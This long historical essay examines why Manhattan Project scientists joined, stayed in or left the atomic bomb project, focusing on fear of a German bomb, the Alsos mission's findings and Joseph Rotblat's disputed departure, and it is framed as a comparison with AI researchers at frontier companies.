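# The Manhattan Project Scientists' Choice to Stay or Leave, and What It Shows About AI Researchers

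## The bomb project and the fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project was the US-led wartime programme, with British and Canadian participation, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Many of its physicists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first, and nearly all of them kept working after that fear had ended. Writers on artificial intelligence often compare them with AI researchers who call their own work dangerous. In a 2023 Atlantic article, *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the University of Chicago political scientist John Mark Hansen held up the atomic scientists as a model for AI developers. Whether the physicists are a good model depends on what they decided and why.

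Most of the AI researchers in this comparison work or used to work at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Many study alignment, or how to make AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. Their gravest warnings usually concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some defend staying in their jobs with a race argument, the argument that we should build a dangerous technology because a worse actor, as Germany was in the 1940s, will otherwise build it first.

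### The weapon and the project

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can break into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain size, called the critical mass, the number of fissions multiplies so fast that the lump blows itself apart in about a millionth of a second. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another to exceed that size. The Nagasaki bomb used conventional explosives to squeeze about six kilograms of plutonium until it was dense enough to react, a method called implosion.

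Producing the fissile material took far more labour than designing the bomb. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and its mass differs from that of the common isotope, uranium-238, by little more than 1%, so a plant has to repeat the separation many times. Plutonium forms in a nuclear reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and chemists must then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. The project pursued both routes. Its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion and its plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, about $390 million, out of a total near $2 billion, according to figures collected in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, many of them construction workers.

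The scientists were a small part of the project. Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs, employed about 2,500 physicists, chemists, mathematicians, machinists, engineers and ordnance experts at its height, equal to about 2% of the project's peak workforce. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, or Met Lab, built the first reactor, which ran on 2 December 1942. By 1943 most of the work had moved to other sites, and Hansen notes that this left the Chicago scientists with time to think about how governments would use the bomb.

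General Leslie Groves of the US Army took command in September 1942 and secured the highest wartime priority for materials. He insisted on the theoretical physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos, over the objections of security officers who distrusted Oppenheimer's left-wing past. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, thought Oppenheimer had a gift for the job. He told the Oppenheimer biographer Martin Sherwin in 1989 that people at meetings of section heads waited for Oppenheimer's summary to understand what their colleagues had just said (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, hosted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History).

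Groves and Oppenheimer differed over secrecy. The mathematician John Lamperti recounts in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (2012) that Groves wanted each person to know their own task and as little as possible about the rest, a policy called compartmentalization. Oppenheimer and others answered that nobody could do science that way, and they won considerable openness inside Los Alamos. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) that the secrecy was mainly meant to keep the Germans from learning of the work. It also kept most of the project's scientists away from intelligence about Germany and discussions of targets, though their reason for being there depended on both.

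### The argument for an Allied bomb

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938. Within months, physicists in several countries saw that a chain reaction might be possible, and refugees from Hitler were among the most alarmed. Three Hungarians in the United States, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt. The *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, warned that recent work might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type".

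Einstein had two pieces of evidence about Germany. It had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German Foreign Office official, belonged to a Berlin institute where researchers were repeating American uranium experiments. Einstein suggested that the second fact might explain the first.

The outbreak of war delayed delivery of the letter until 11 October, when the economist Alexander Sachs took it to the White House. By Sachs's account, Roosevelt agreed that the aim was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up." Roosevelt then set up a Uranium Committee with $6,000 for research (Carnegie Endowment, 2005), but the committee did very little for two years. The letter therefore had less effect than its fame suggests, though people have judged it as if it had started the bomb project. Hansen calls it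 the nuclear age's first great act of scientific responsibility, while Einstein came to call it "the greatest mistake" of his life, according to the notes in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997).

Two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out the argument in full in Birmingham in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. Earlier discussion had mostly assumed slow neutrons and ordinary uranium, which would not explode with any great force. Frisch and Peierls considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 and concluded that about a pound of it would explode like 1,000 tons of dynamite. The pound was a serious underestimate, but the physics was otherwise sound. From it they reasoned as follows:

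1. Scientists had already published all the theory a bomb-maker needed, so Germany might well be building the weapon.
2. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because a separation plant need not be large enough to attract attention.
3. No shelter could protect a population, and the most effective reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb."
4. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would be too late.
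5. Britain should therefore begin production at once, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon.

Frisch and Peierls admitted that they had no information about any German work, and thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had yet had the idea. But as long as a country could not rule out a German bomb, they saw its ignorance as a reason to build one. They did not similarly support using the bomb first. They wrote that the bomb's radioactivity would spread on the wind and kill so many civilians that this "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". Their argument justified a bomb only as a deterrent against a German one, and only while a German bomb remained possible.

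To the refugees, who knew German physics well, that possibility felt almost certain. They had studied and worked with the people they now feared, above all Werner Heisenberg, the Nobel laureate who became the leading scientist in German uranium research. Many thought Germany might be two years ahead. Without proof to the contrary, they assumed that the best German scientists had all of German industry behind them, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014).

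The fear reached well beyond the refugees. In *“Always” the target?* (1995), Arjun Makhijani found from archival records that the chemist Harold Urey, another Nobel laureate, urged Groves in the summer of 1943 to warn the American public of a possible atomic attack. Groves ignored the suggestion. That August the Military Policy Committee, the small group that supervised the project, considered that the United States might have to "stand the first punishing blows" before it could retaliate with its own bombs. Rotblat told his interviewer in 1989 that fear of the Germans was the only reason he had worked on the bomb. He had left the project on grounds of conscience and so had reason to remember it that way, but the documents from 1943 show that the fear was real.

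Looking back, Lamperti believes the world would have been better off if the Allies had never built the bomb. But he cannot see how anyone could have justified deciding against it in 1940 or 1941, and he knows of no well-informed Western physicist who tried. Given what people knew then, the case for starting was strong, though it is harder to say how long it stayed strong.

### What Germany was doing

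Roosevelt approved a full production programme in June 1942 by writing "VB OK FDR" on the cover letter of a report from his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, and the chemist James Conant. In *FDR and the bomb* (2016), Wellerstein notes that Bush and Conant described plants and organisation in great detail but never specified whether the weapon was for deterrence, demonstration or attack.

In the same months, Germany moved away from building a bomb. In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, the German authorities ordered a halt to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army Ordnance Office, which had run the uranium work since 1939, reviewed it in February 1942 and decided to hand it back to the civilian Reich Research Council. In June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, became convinced that pursuing a bomb was futile and put his resources into the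 V-2 rocket instead. Research on reactors continued on a small scale. Its budget for the whole war was an estimated 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2.

Historians still argue over why Germany did not build a bomb. Mark Walker, the leading authority, holds that the German scientists did as much as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree. They find no German equivalent of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, no work on fast neutrons in uranium-235 and no attempt to follow up the plutonium route after 1940, and they conclude that Germany never began a bomb programme. In *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn’s Copenhagen* (2016), Wellerstein credits the Germans with more understanding. Their Army Ordnance Office made a good estimate in 1942 that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and officials judged the enterprise too risky and expensive.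 He regards the popular story of a close race as a damaging error because people use it to cover over the moral questions on the American side. These historians disagree about what German physicists understood and how hard they tried, but none of them finds an industrial bomb programme. By the summer of 1942, when the American programme began in earnest, Germany had nothing comparable.

The Allies did not know this, but some of them had clues. Peierls read the German physics journals during the first years of the war and saw no sign of a crash programme. "On the whole, my findings were reassuring," he wrote later. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, a colleague who was also spying for the Soviet Union, surveyed about six months of German papers and did not sound very alarmed. Prominent German physicists kept publishing on cosmic rays and other subjects unrelated to weapons, which suggested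 that they had time to spare. In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Major Robert Furman, Groves's intelligence aide, about a newly published German paper on uranium. Taken at face value, the paper implied that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that they might be feigning ignorance.

British intelligence may have had more direct evidence. In a 1986 book, Arnold Kramish described an agent, Paul Rosbaud, who told London during the war that Germany had given up on a bomb. The conference abstract *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* calls the story thinly documented. In any case, it did not reassure Washington. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that they were still worried about being behind Germany. Popp and colleagues think an attentive reader of German journals could have learned a good deal, but they accept that no prudent intelligence officer would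 have treated the journals as proof. Until 1944, then, a physicist at Los Alamos had decent grounds to keep fearing a German bomb and few ways to check whether the fear was justified.

### Alsos and the major's answer

In the autumn of 1943 General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, proposed that the Manhattan Project gather its own intelligence in Europe. Regular military intelligence officers could not do the job because secrecy rules kept them from learning anything about atomic energy. The resulting mission was code-named Alsos. Groves was horrified to learn that this was Greek for "groves", and kept the name only because changing it would have drawn attention. Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash commanded the mission, and the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit became its scientific head. Goudsmit knew the languages and many of the European physicists. He had never worked on the bomb,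 so he had no secrets to betray if the Germans caught him.

Early interviews suggested that Germany was far from having a bomb. Two Italian physicists guessed that it would take at least ten years. In Paris, in August 1944, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory the Germans had used, thought they had made little progress. The decisive evidence came from the university at Strasbourg, which Allied troops entered in November 1944. Goudsmit and a colleague were reading captured files by candlelight, with artillery firing across the river, when both yelled at the same moment. In a passage that HistoryNet reproduces, Goudsmit said the papers showed that "Germany had no atom bomb" and little prospect of one soon. The Germans had not begun to separate uranium-235 and had never achieved a chain reaction, which put them about where the Americans had been in 1940. Goudsmit was struck by the "pitiful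 smallness of the whole enterprise."

It is harder to establish who learned of this, and when. Alsos answered to Groves, and Lamperti writes that the Los Alamos scientists did not receive its findings, although the conclusion became generally understood there. Rotblat left that December without knowing of Goudsmit's mission. He had inferred from the size of the American effort that Germany could not mount a similar one. In *Alsos* (1948), a review of Goudsmit's memoir, the physicist Nevill Mott took the evidence from Strasbourg as the first certain proof and noted that Goudsmit had left open whether the Allies already had enough evidence to discount the danger.

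Groves wrote as though some danger remained until April 1945. That month Alsos found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, most of the supply in Europe, and Groves told Marshall that its capture "would seem to remove definitely any possibility" of a German atomic weapon in the war. His caution about hidden ore was reasonable for a general, but it meant that officials became certain Germany would not have a bomb only weeks before its defeat.

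Goudsmit assumed that the Strasbourg discovery would change American plans. Early in 1945, by Lamperti's dating, he told an Army major whom Groves had assigned to accompany him that it was wonderful the Germans had no atom bomb, since now the Americans would not have to use theirs. The major answered, "if we have such a weapon, we are going to use it." Goudsmit published the exchange after Hiroshima and may have remembered the words as sharper than they were. But wartime documents show that senior officials held similar views well before the major spoke.

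On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee discussed where to drop the first bomb, and the general view favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. The members reasoned that the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use a bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". On 23 April 1945 Groves wrote to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan."

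The claim that Japan was "always" the target is probably too strong. Makhijani, who brought these papers together, calls the evidence fragmentary and the meeting of May 1943 a blue-sky exercise. Groves later recalled that Roosevelt asked him in December 1944 whether a bomb could be ready for use on Germany, which would be an odd question if Roosevelt had already settled on Japan. The papers do establish that the planners and the scientists had different understandings of the target. When Makhijani showed the 1943 memo to Hans Bethe, who had headed the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, Bethe was amazed, because he had believed until Germany surrendered that it was the first target. Glenn Seaborg, who had led the team that first isolated plutonium, remembered thinking the same in 1944. Makhijani asks how many scientists would have left had they known, but it is impossible to tell from the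 surviving documents.

Officials had their own reasons to finish the bomb. They had spent some $2 billion without telling most of Congress what it was for. James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism." Makhijani argues in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* (2025) that the programme sped up in December 1944, after the news from Strasbourg, so that the bombs would be ready before the war ended. Wellerstein, quoted in the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. On his reading, scientists such as Szilard, who urged the bomb in 1939 and opposed its use in 1945, kept the same view while the purpose of the project changed.

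Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. Anyone who kept working on the bomb after that needed a reason other than fear of a German bomb. For many, the reason was the war against Japan, though nobody at Los Alamos had feared a Japanese bomb. In June a committee of Met Lab scientists urged the government to demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited place before using it against Japan. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* records that the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use, rejected the idea.

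### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann split uranium in Berlin. |
| 2 August 1939 | Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt. |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls describe a workable bomb and argue for an Allied deterrent. |
| February–June 1942 | The German Army gives up the uranium project, and Speer turns to rockets. |
| June 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale production. |
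| 2 December 1942 | The first reactor runs in Chicago. |
| November 1944 | Alsos finds the Strasbourg papers. |
| December 1944 | Rotblat leaves Los Alamos. |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany surrenders. |
| 21 June 1945 | The Interim Committee recommends using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists test a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert. |
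| 6 and 9 August 1945 | US aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing 150,000 to 220,000 people immediately or in time, by the estimate in The Atlantic. |

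## Joseph Rotblat, who left, and the physicists who refused to join

Joseph Rotblat gave up his work on the bomb in December 1944, five months before Germany surrendered. Writers usually describe him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, and contrast him with the hundreds who stayed. Most of that story comes from an account Rotblat published four decades later. Historians who have since studied his papers and the diplomacy around his departure think he left out a good deal.

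### The story Rotblat told

Rotblat had scruples about the bomb before the war. Working in Warsaw early in 1939, he was one of several physicists whose experiments showed that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, from 1998, he recalled that the idea of a bomb came to him that February. He tried to put it out of his mind because he did not think scientists should make weapons of mass destruction. In a 1985 passage quoted by The Independent, he compared himself to someone ignoring the first signs of a fatal disease. He feared at the time that somebody else would build the weapon.

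In April 1939 Rotblat moved to Liverpool to work with James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. On a visit home that August, he took the problem to his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein. Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with the physics. He would not advise Rotblat on the morality but said he would never do such work himself, according to a passage by Rotblat reproduced in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*. War broke out two days after Rotblat got back to Liverpool, and Germany overran Poland within weeks. "My scruples were finally overcome," he wrote.

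Rotblat overcame his moral doubts by reasoning that the Allies needed a bomb "in order that it should not be used." Frisch and Peierls, who did not know of his work, made the same deterrence argument a few months later. Rotblat admitted to a National Security Archive interviewer that the argument had served to still his conscience.

Rotblat was an early and important contributor to the British bomb project. *Joseph Rotblat* (Finney, 2007) describes a meeting in late November 1939 at which he told Chadwick that an effective bomb would need fast neutrons. Chadwick hardly responded, and Rotblat left discouraged. A few days later Chadwick came to find him and they planned the experiments. By mid-1941 Rotblat and two assistants had measured many of the quantities that Frisch and Peierls had only been able to estimate, and Chadwick used the results in the report that launched a serious British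 programme. In the 1989 interview with Martin Sherwin, hosted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Rotblat said he had felt more responsible than his colleagues because other people had recruited them, while he had started on his own initiative.

Rotblat described what happened next in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, part of which the museum reproduces as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 he was living with the Chadwicks at Los Alamos, and General Groves often came to dinner on his visits. One evening Groves remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, whose pact with Hitler had made the invasion of Poland possible. But thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and he felt "deeply the sense of betrayal of an ally."

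Conversations with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr added to Rotblat's unease. Rotblat owned a radio that could pick up the BBC, and Bohr used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the news. Sometimes Bohr stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he foresaw between East and West. Until then, Rotblat had been thinking only about Germany.

The size of the American effort had already made Rotblat doubt that Germany could match it, and the war in Europe looked likely to end before the bomb was ready. When it became evident towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to go home. His essay is vague about how he found out, but in later interviews he named Chadwick as the source.

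Chadwick took the request to the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who showed him a thick dossier on Rotblat. Security agents believed that Rotblat had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. He had in fact been meeting a woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. The agents had attached dates to the supposed conversations, and Rotblat could show that some of the dates were impossible. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick therefore agreed on the cover story that Rotblat was worried about his wife, Tola, who was still in Poland.

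Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Before leaving Los Alamos he had packed all his research notes and letters in a box, and Chadwick helped him put it on the train from Washington to New York. When he got off a few hours later, the box was missing. Nobody recovered it, and some suspect that the security chief at Los Alamos had it taken, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

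### Testing the account

Rotblat wrote that he had omitted all "extraneous personal elements" from his account, "but their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant." In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) recalls hearing Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, point to that sentence at a public session and argue that the omissions mattered a great deal.

Groves's remark is the most famous part of the story, but it is known only from Rotblat's memory, and he gave different versions of it. In 1985 he said he might not have the exact words. In another telling, which Lamperti quotes, he said he remembered them "to this day", and he had Groves call subduing the Russians the "whole purpose" of the project. When he spoke to Sherwin in 1989, he had Groves call it only one of the purposes. The difference matters because, in the "whole purpose" version, Groves was admitting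 that he had misled his scientists, not just planning for the next war. Chadwick sat at the same table, but by Rotblat's account he did not respond. Rotblat thought he might have told one colleague about the remark at the time.

Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, checked the story against the general's appointment book and reported the results in a comment on Wellerstein's article. Groves visited Los Alamos on 1–3 March and 25–29 March 1944, so the dinner could have taken place, most likely during the second visit. Norris also found that Rotblat had called at Groves's Washington office on 25 February, and concluded that Rotblat had been at Los Alamos for less than a month when he heard the remark, although Rotblat remembered arriving in January. Brown considers the remark "not implausible". Wellerstein agrees, but thinks there is something "too perfect" about it.

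Norris asked why, if the remark was such a shock, Rotblat worked on for another eight months. Part of the answer is that Rotblat did not claim to have left because of it. He told the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who described their e-mails in The New York Review of Books in 2005, that the remark had shocked him but that the news about Germany had made him decide. In the 1998 interview he said he had realised soon after arriving that his fear of a German bomb was probably groundless. He had joined to deter such a bomb, and he stayed, unhappily, because he could not rule out that Germany would find a shortcut. The eight-month gap is therefore more of a problem for the popular version, in which a horrified Rotblat walks out over Groves's candour, than for his own account.

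The date of Chadwick's news is also uncertain. Rotblat told Sherwin that he heard it in October 1944. Sherwin questioned this, since Alsos did not find the decisive papers at Strasbourg until November, but Rotblat insisted that he was sure. After 45 years he could easily have been wrong by a month or two. October is still plausible, because Chadwick headed the British Mission in Washington by then and had shared intelligence with Rotblat before. On an earlier visit, Chadwick described strange German constructions on the Channel coast and asked whether the Germans could poison London with radioactive shells. Rotblat calculated that they could not make enough material.

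The other reason is the timing. Norris writes that Groves himself became convinced that Germany had no bomb at the end of November or the beginning of December, and Lamperti writes that Rotblat left Los Alamos on 8 December. If Chadwick's information came from Strasbourg, Rotblat had to hear the news, decide to leave, answer a charge of espionage and pack, all in little more than a week. If he heard in October, he had enough time, and an earlier, less certain report could have reached Chadwick by then.

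### Whether Chadwick pushed him out

Brown's main challenge concerns Rotblat's nationality. When Roosevelt and Churchill agreed on nuclear cooperation at Quebec in August 1943, they limited the British team to British subjects. The British government naturalised Frisch, Peierls and Klaus Fuchs overnight. Rotblat refused British citizenship because he intended to return to Poland after the war and rebuild its science, and his colleagues sailed without him. Two weeks later Chadwick cabled him to pack his bags. Groves had agreed to make an exception, though according to Wellerstein only after interviewing Rotblat in person. Groves did not want people taking the bomb's secrets to other countries after the war.

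At the end of 1944, several French scientists became a similar worry. The British had brought them into the project, and Groves had kept them in Canada, away from American data. After Paris was liberated, they wanted to go back and see their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist. This alarmed Groves and led to a row between Washington and London. Brown argues that it suited Chadwick to simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British from his delegation. On this view, Rotblat, who was still a Polish citizen, was partly pushed out.

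The argument explains why Chadwick might have wanted Rotblat gone, but it fits the dates less well. Wellerstein notes that the French dispute surfaced in December, the month Rotblat left. If Chadwick gave him the news about Germany in October and Rotblat asked to leave soon afterwards, his request came before the dispute. Rotblat also remembered that Chadwick was unhappy about the request and told him to stay, because his departure would cause trouble with the Americans. That memory flatters Rotblat, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chadwick was already looking for a way to remove him.

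Chadwick came to see "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in having Rotblat back in Liverpool (Brown, 2025, *The physicist who fought war and cancer*). Nobody in England had wider experience of the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, and Rotblat knew a great deal about the equipment at Los Alamos and Chicago. It is quite possible that Rotblat asked to leave because of Germany and Chadwick let him go because of the French and the cyclotron.

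Rotblat also had personal reasons to leave, and he acknowledged to Sherwin that the cover story was partly true. In August 1939 he had taken the train back to England without Tola, who was recovering from appendicitis and too ill to travel. Her last letter was dated December 1939, so he had heard nothing from her for five years when he asked to leave. He did not learn until March 1945, from his brother-in-law, that the Nazis had murdered her at the Belzec extermination camp.

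Rotblat also gave differing accounts of his friendship with Elspeth Bobbs in Santa Fe. In 1985 he described his visits to her as purely altruistic. In an unpublished article quoted in The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat*, he wrote that he had grown "more and more disillusioned and unhappy" with his work and found it "a great relaxation" to talk to someone outside the project. They discussed books, the war, his wife and his plans to return to Poland, but never the bomb. This somewhat supports his claim that he was unhappy well before he left, and shows how much he wanted to go home.

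In *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), Martin Underwood, a physicist who has written extensively on Rotblat, reports that Rotblat's papers are "inconsistent with some aspects of his account" and considers how the contradictions could have come about. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's *The Papers of Professor Sir Joseph Rotblat*, part of the collection is still closed while archivists catalogue it, so more may yet emerge.

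Brown now calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than the moralistic account of 1985, "but no less noble." They do seem to have been more complicated. Whether they were as noble depends on Rotblat's motive, and he is nearly the only witness to it because security officers prevented him from stating it at the time. Still, the accounts he gave to several interviewers over many years agree on the central point, that he joined because of Germany and left when he believed Germany was out of the race. None of Brown's evidence contradicts this, but it does undermine the picture of a man acting from conscience alone, against the wishes of everyone above him.

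His position also made leaving easier for him than for most of his colleagues. He answered to Chadwick rather than to Oppenheimer, and he had a laboratory in Liverpool to return to.

### A slower break with the bomb

Rotblat wrote in 1985 that work on the bomb had convinced him that even pure research soon finds applications, and that he wanted to decide how his own work was used. He chose medicine and, over more than five years, "completely changed the direction" of his research. *Joseph Rotblat's return to Liverpool University* (Underwood, 2011) lists a memo on nuclear research that he wrote in February 1945, within two months of his return. Chadwick wanted him to revive cyclotron research and collate the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing back from the Manhattan Project.

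Rotblat planned a far more powerful accelerator and persuaded the steel manufacturers to make magnet poles 156 inches across instead of 120, which raised its design energy from 250 to 400 million electron volts. To save on shielding, he proposed putting it in the crypt of an unfinished cathedral. He also led panels on accelerators and particle detectors for the government's nuclear physics subcommittee. Lamperti says that Rotblat did no further weapons work, which may well be true. But Brown points out that he went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would join Britain's atomic programme, so he had not yet cut himself off from the science and the institutions that would build the next bombs.

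Hiroshima seems to have changed Rotblat more than leaving Los Alamos did. The news shocked him, because he had promised to have no further contact with his former colleagues and did not know how far they had got. A week later Chadwick's wife, Aileen, wrote to him of "much jubilation at success", but he was in despair. He knew from Los Alamos that a hydrogen bomb might be possible, and he remembered what Bohr had said about an arms race. According to Brown, Rotblat resolved during this period to campaign against nuclear weapons and to leave nuclear physics for medicine.

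Rotblat also later rejected the argument that had led him to join the project, that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one. According to Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he came to believe that Hitler would have used a bomb whatever the consequences. He then proposed a moratorium on research related to nuclear weapons, and his Liverpool colleagues seem to have received the idea warmly.

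He began with small steps in medicine, such as using radioactive iodine to examine patients' thyroid glands. In 1949 he applied for the chair of physics at the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. Chadwick tried hard to keep him, and warned that Rotblat was close to election to the Royal Society but would never get in if he took the job. He took it in 1950, and the society did not elect him until he was 86, after Peierls had taken up his case. At the hospital he studied the effects of radiation on living tissue, and with the physician Patricia Lindop he ran a long study that eventually used a colony of 30,000 mice.

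His campaigning grew out of the same expertise. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive dust. Rotblat had explained the new weapon on BBC television, where he impressed the philosopher Bertrand Russell. After a Japanese scientist told him what the dust contained, he worked out that most of the explosive energy had come from fission. This meant the bomb was far more powerful and dirtier than he had told viewers. He published the finding despite official opposition, while the British Cabinet was secretly deciding to build its own hydrogen bombs.

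In 1955 Rotblat signed a manifesto by Russell and Einstein on the danger of nuclear war. It led to the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 in the Nova Scotia village of that name and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Rotblat helped run them for the rest of his life, and he and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He did not claim to have found the right answer in 1944. When he asked in 1985 whether scientists had learned enough to avoid repeating their mistakes, he wrote, "I am not sure even about myself." He was not an absolute pacifist and could not promise to behave differently if a similar situation arose.

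### Whether he was the only one

The claim that Rotblat was alone varies between sources. GBH's *Interview with Joseph Rotblat, 1986* (1986) introduces him as the only scientist ever to quit working on the Manhattan Project, which can hardly be right for such a large project if it includes people who left for any reason. Lamperti and the museum make the narrower claim that he was the only one to leave for moral reasons. An older profile, the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Joseph Rotblat*, says he left only "ostensibly" on grounds of conscience. Bernstein more carefully writes that Rotblat was the only one "as far as I know."

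Bernstein's caution is sensible, because the project hid this kind of departure well. Security officers forbade Rotblat to give his reason and, by Bernstein's account, threatened him with arrest if he did. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he didn't tell them why he was leaving. Robert Wilson, who led the cyclotron group Rotblat worked in, later said he knew of nobody who had stopped work when the German danger passed. Wellerstein thinks the story did not become public until 1985, and Rotblat told Sherwin he wrote it down only because an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him.

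If another scientist had left for the same reason, agreed to a similar cover story and never received such a request, historians might know the departure only as a family matter or a transfer. Nobody has produced such a case, and a large exodus would have been impossible to hide. It is fair to call Rotblat the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds, though nobody learned of him for forty years.

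### Physicists who stayed out

Other scientists declined to join at all. The best-documented case is Isidor Rabi, whom Oppenheimer wanted as associate director of Los Alamos. Rabi was already associate director of the laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developed radar, and he thought radar mattered more. "I'm very serious about this war," he recalled telling Oppenheimer. "We could lose it with insufficient radar." He turned out to be right, since radar helped the Allies against German aircraft and submarines, while the bomb arrived too late for the war in Europe. Lamperti, who takes the story from Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, suspects that moving physicists from radar to the bomb somewhat prolonged the war against Germany.

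Rabi also refused because his wife did not want to move, and they thought it would be bad for the children. He disliked bombing too, and traced this to photographs he had seen in 1933 of a Shanghai suburb after a Japanese raid. A bomb, he said, "falls on the just and the unjust." But he did not apply this principle strictly. He knew that his radar sets guided Allied bombers to German cities, and said he minded this less because the victims were Nazis. He later accepted the atomic bombings of Japan as a way to end the war quickly. He also did some consulting at Los Alamos. His refusal rested mainly on his judgement about where a physicist could do most to beat Hitler, though he also had a moral objection.

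Lamperti thinks Rabi came about as close as anyone to deciding against the bomb at the start. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch had worked out early in 1939 how a uranium nucleus splits. Frisch went on to write the memorandum with Peierls and join the team at Los Alamos, but Meitner, by then in exile in Sweden, refused to have anything to do with the bomb. Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb* that Max Born, a German refugee in Edinburgh who had supervised Oppenheimer's doctorate, also refused.

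Meitner and Born count against the idea that fear of Germany left physicists no choice. Meitner had spent three decades in Berlin, most of them working with Otto Hahn, and the Nazis had driven both her and Born from their posts. They had as much reason to fear a German bomb as Szilard or Peierls did. Refusing to build a bomb themselves didn't commit them to the view that nobody should, and they may have thought that someone on the Allied side ought to.

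Franco Rasetti was one of Enrico Fermi's closest collaborators in Rome before he emigrated to Quebec in 1939. Fermi went on to build the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, but Rasetti turned down an invitation to join the Anglo-Canadian atomic project in Montreal because he did not want to put physics to that use. After the war he spent more and more of his time studying fossils and alpine plants.

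Wertenstein belongs with these physicists too, though nobody was in a position to recruit him. He had told Rotblat in 1939 that he would never do such work, and weeks later he was living under German occupation. In 1944 he escaped to Budapest, where a shell killed him near the end of the war.

These refusals matter because people with strong objections to a project tend not to join it, so a count of resignations misses them. Suppose a project invites 100 physicists. Ten refuse on principle and 90 join, one of whom later resigns, also on principle. Among those who joined, one in 90 acted on a moral objection, but among everyone invited, 11 in 100 did. These numbers are invented, and nobody has compiled a list of invitations to Los Alamos from which to calculate the real ones. Refusals are also harder to find than resignations, because a person who never arrived left no work behind at the laboratory.

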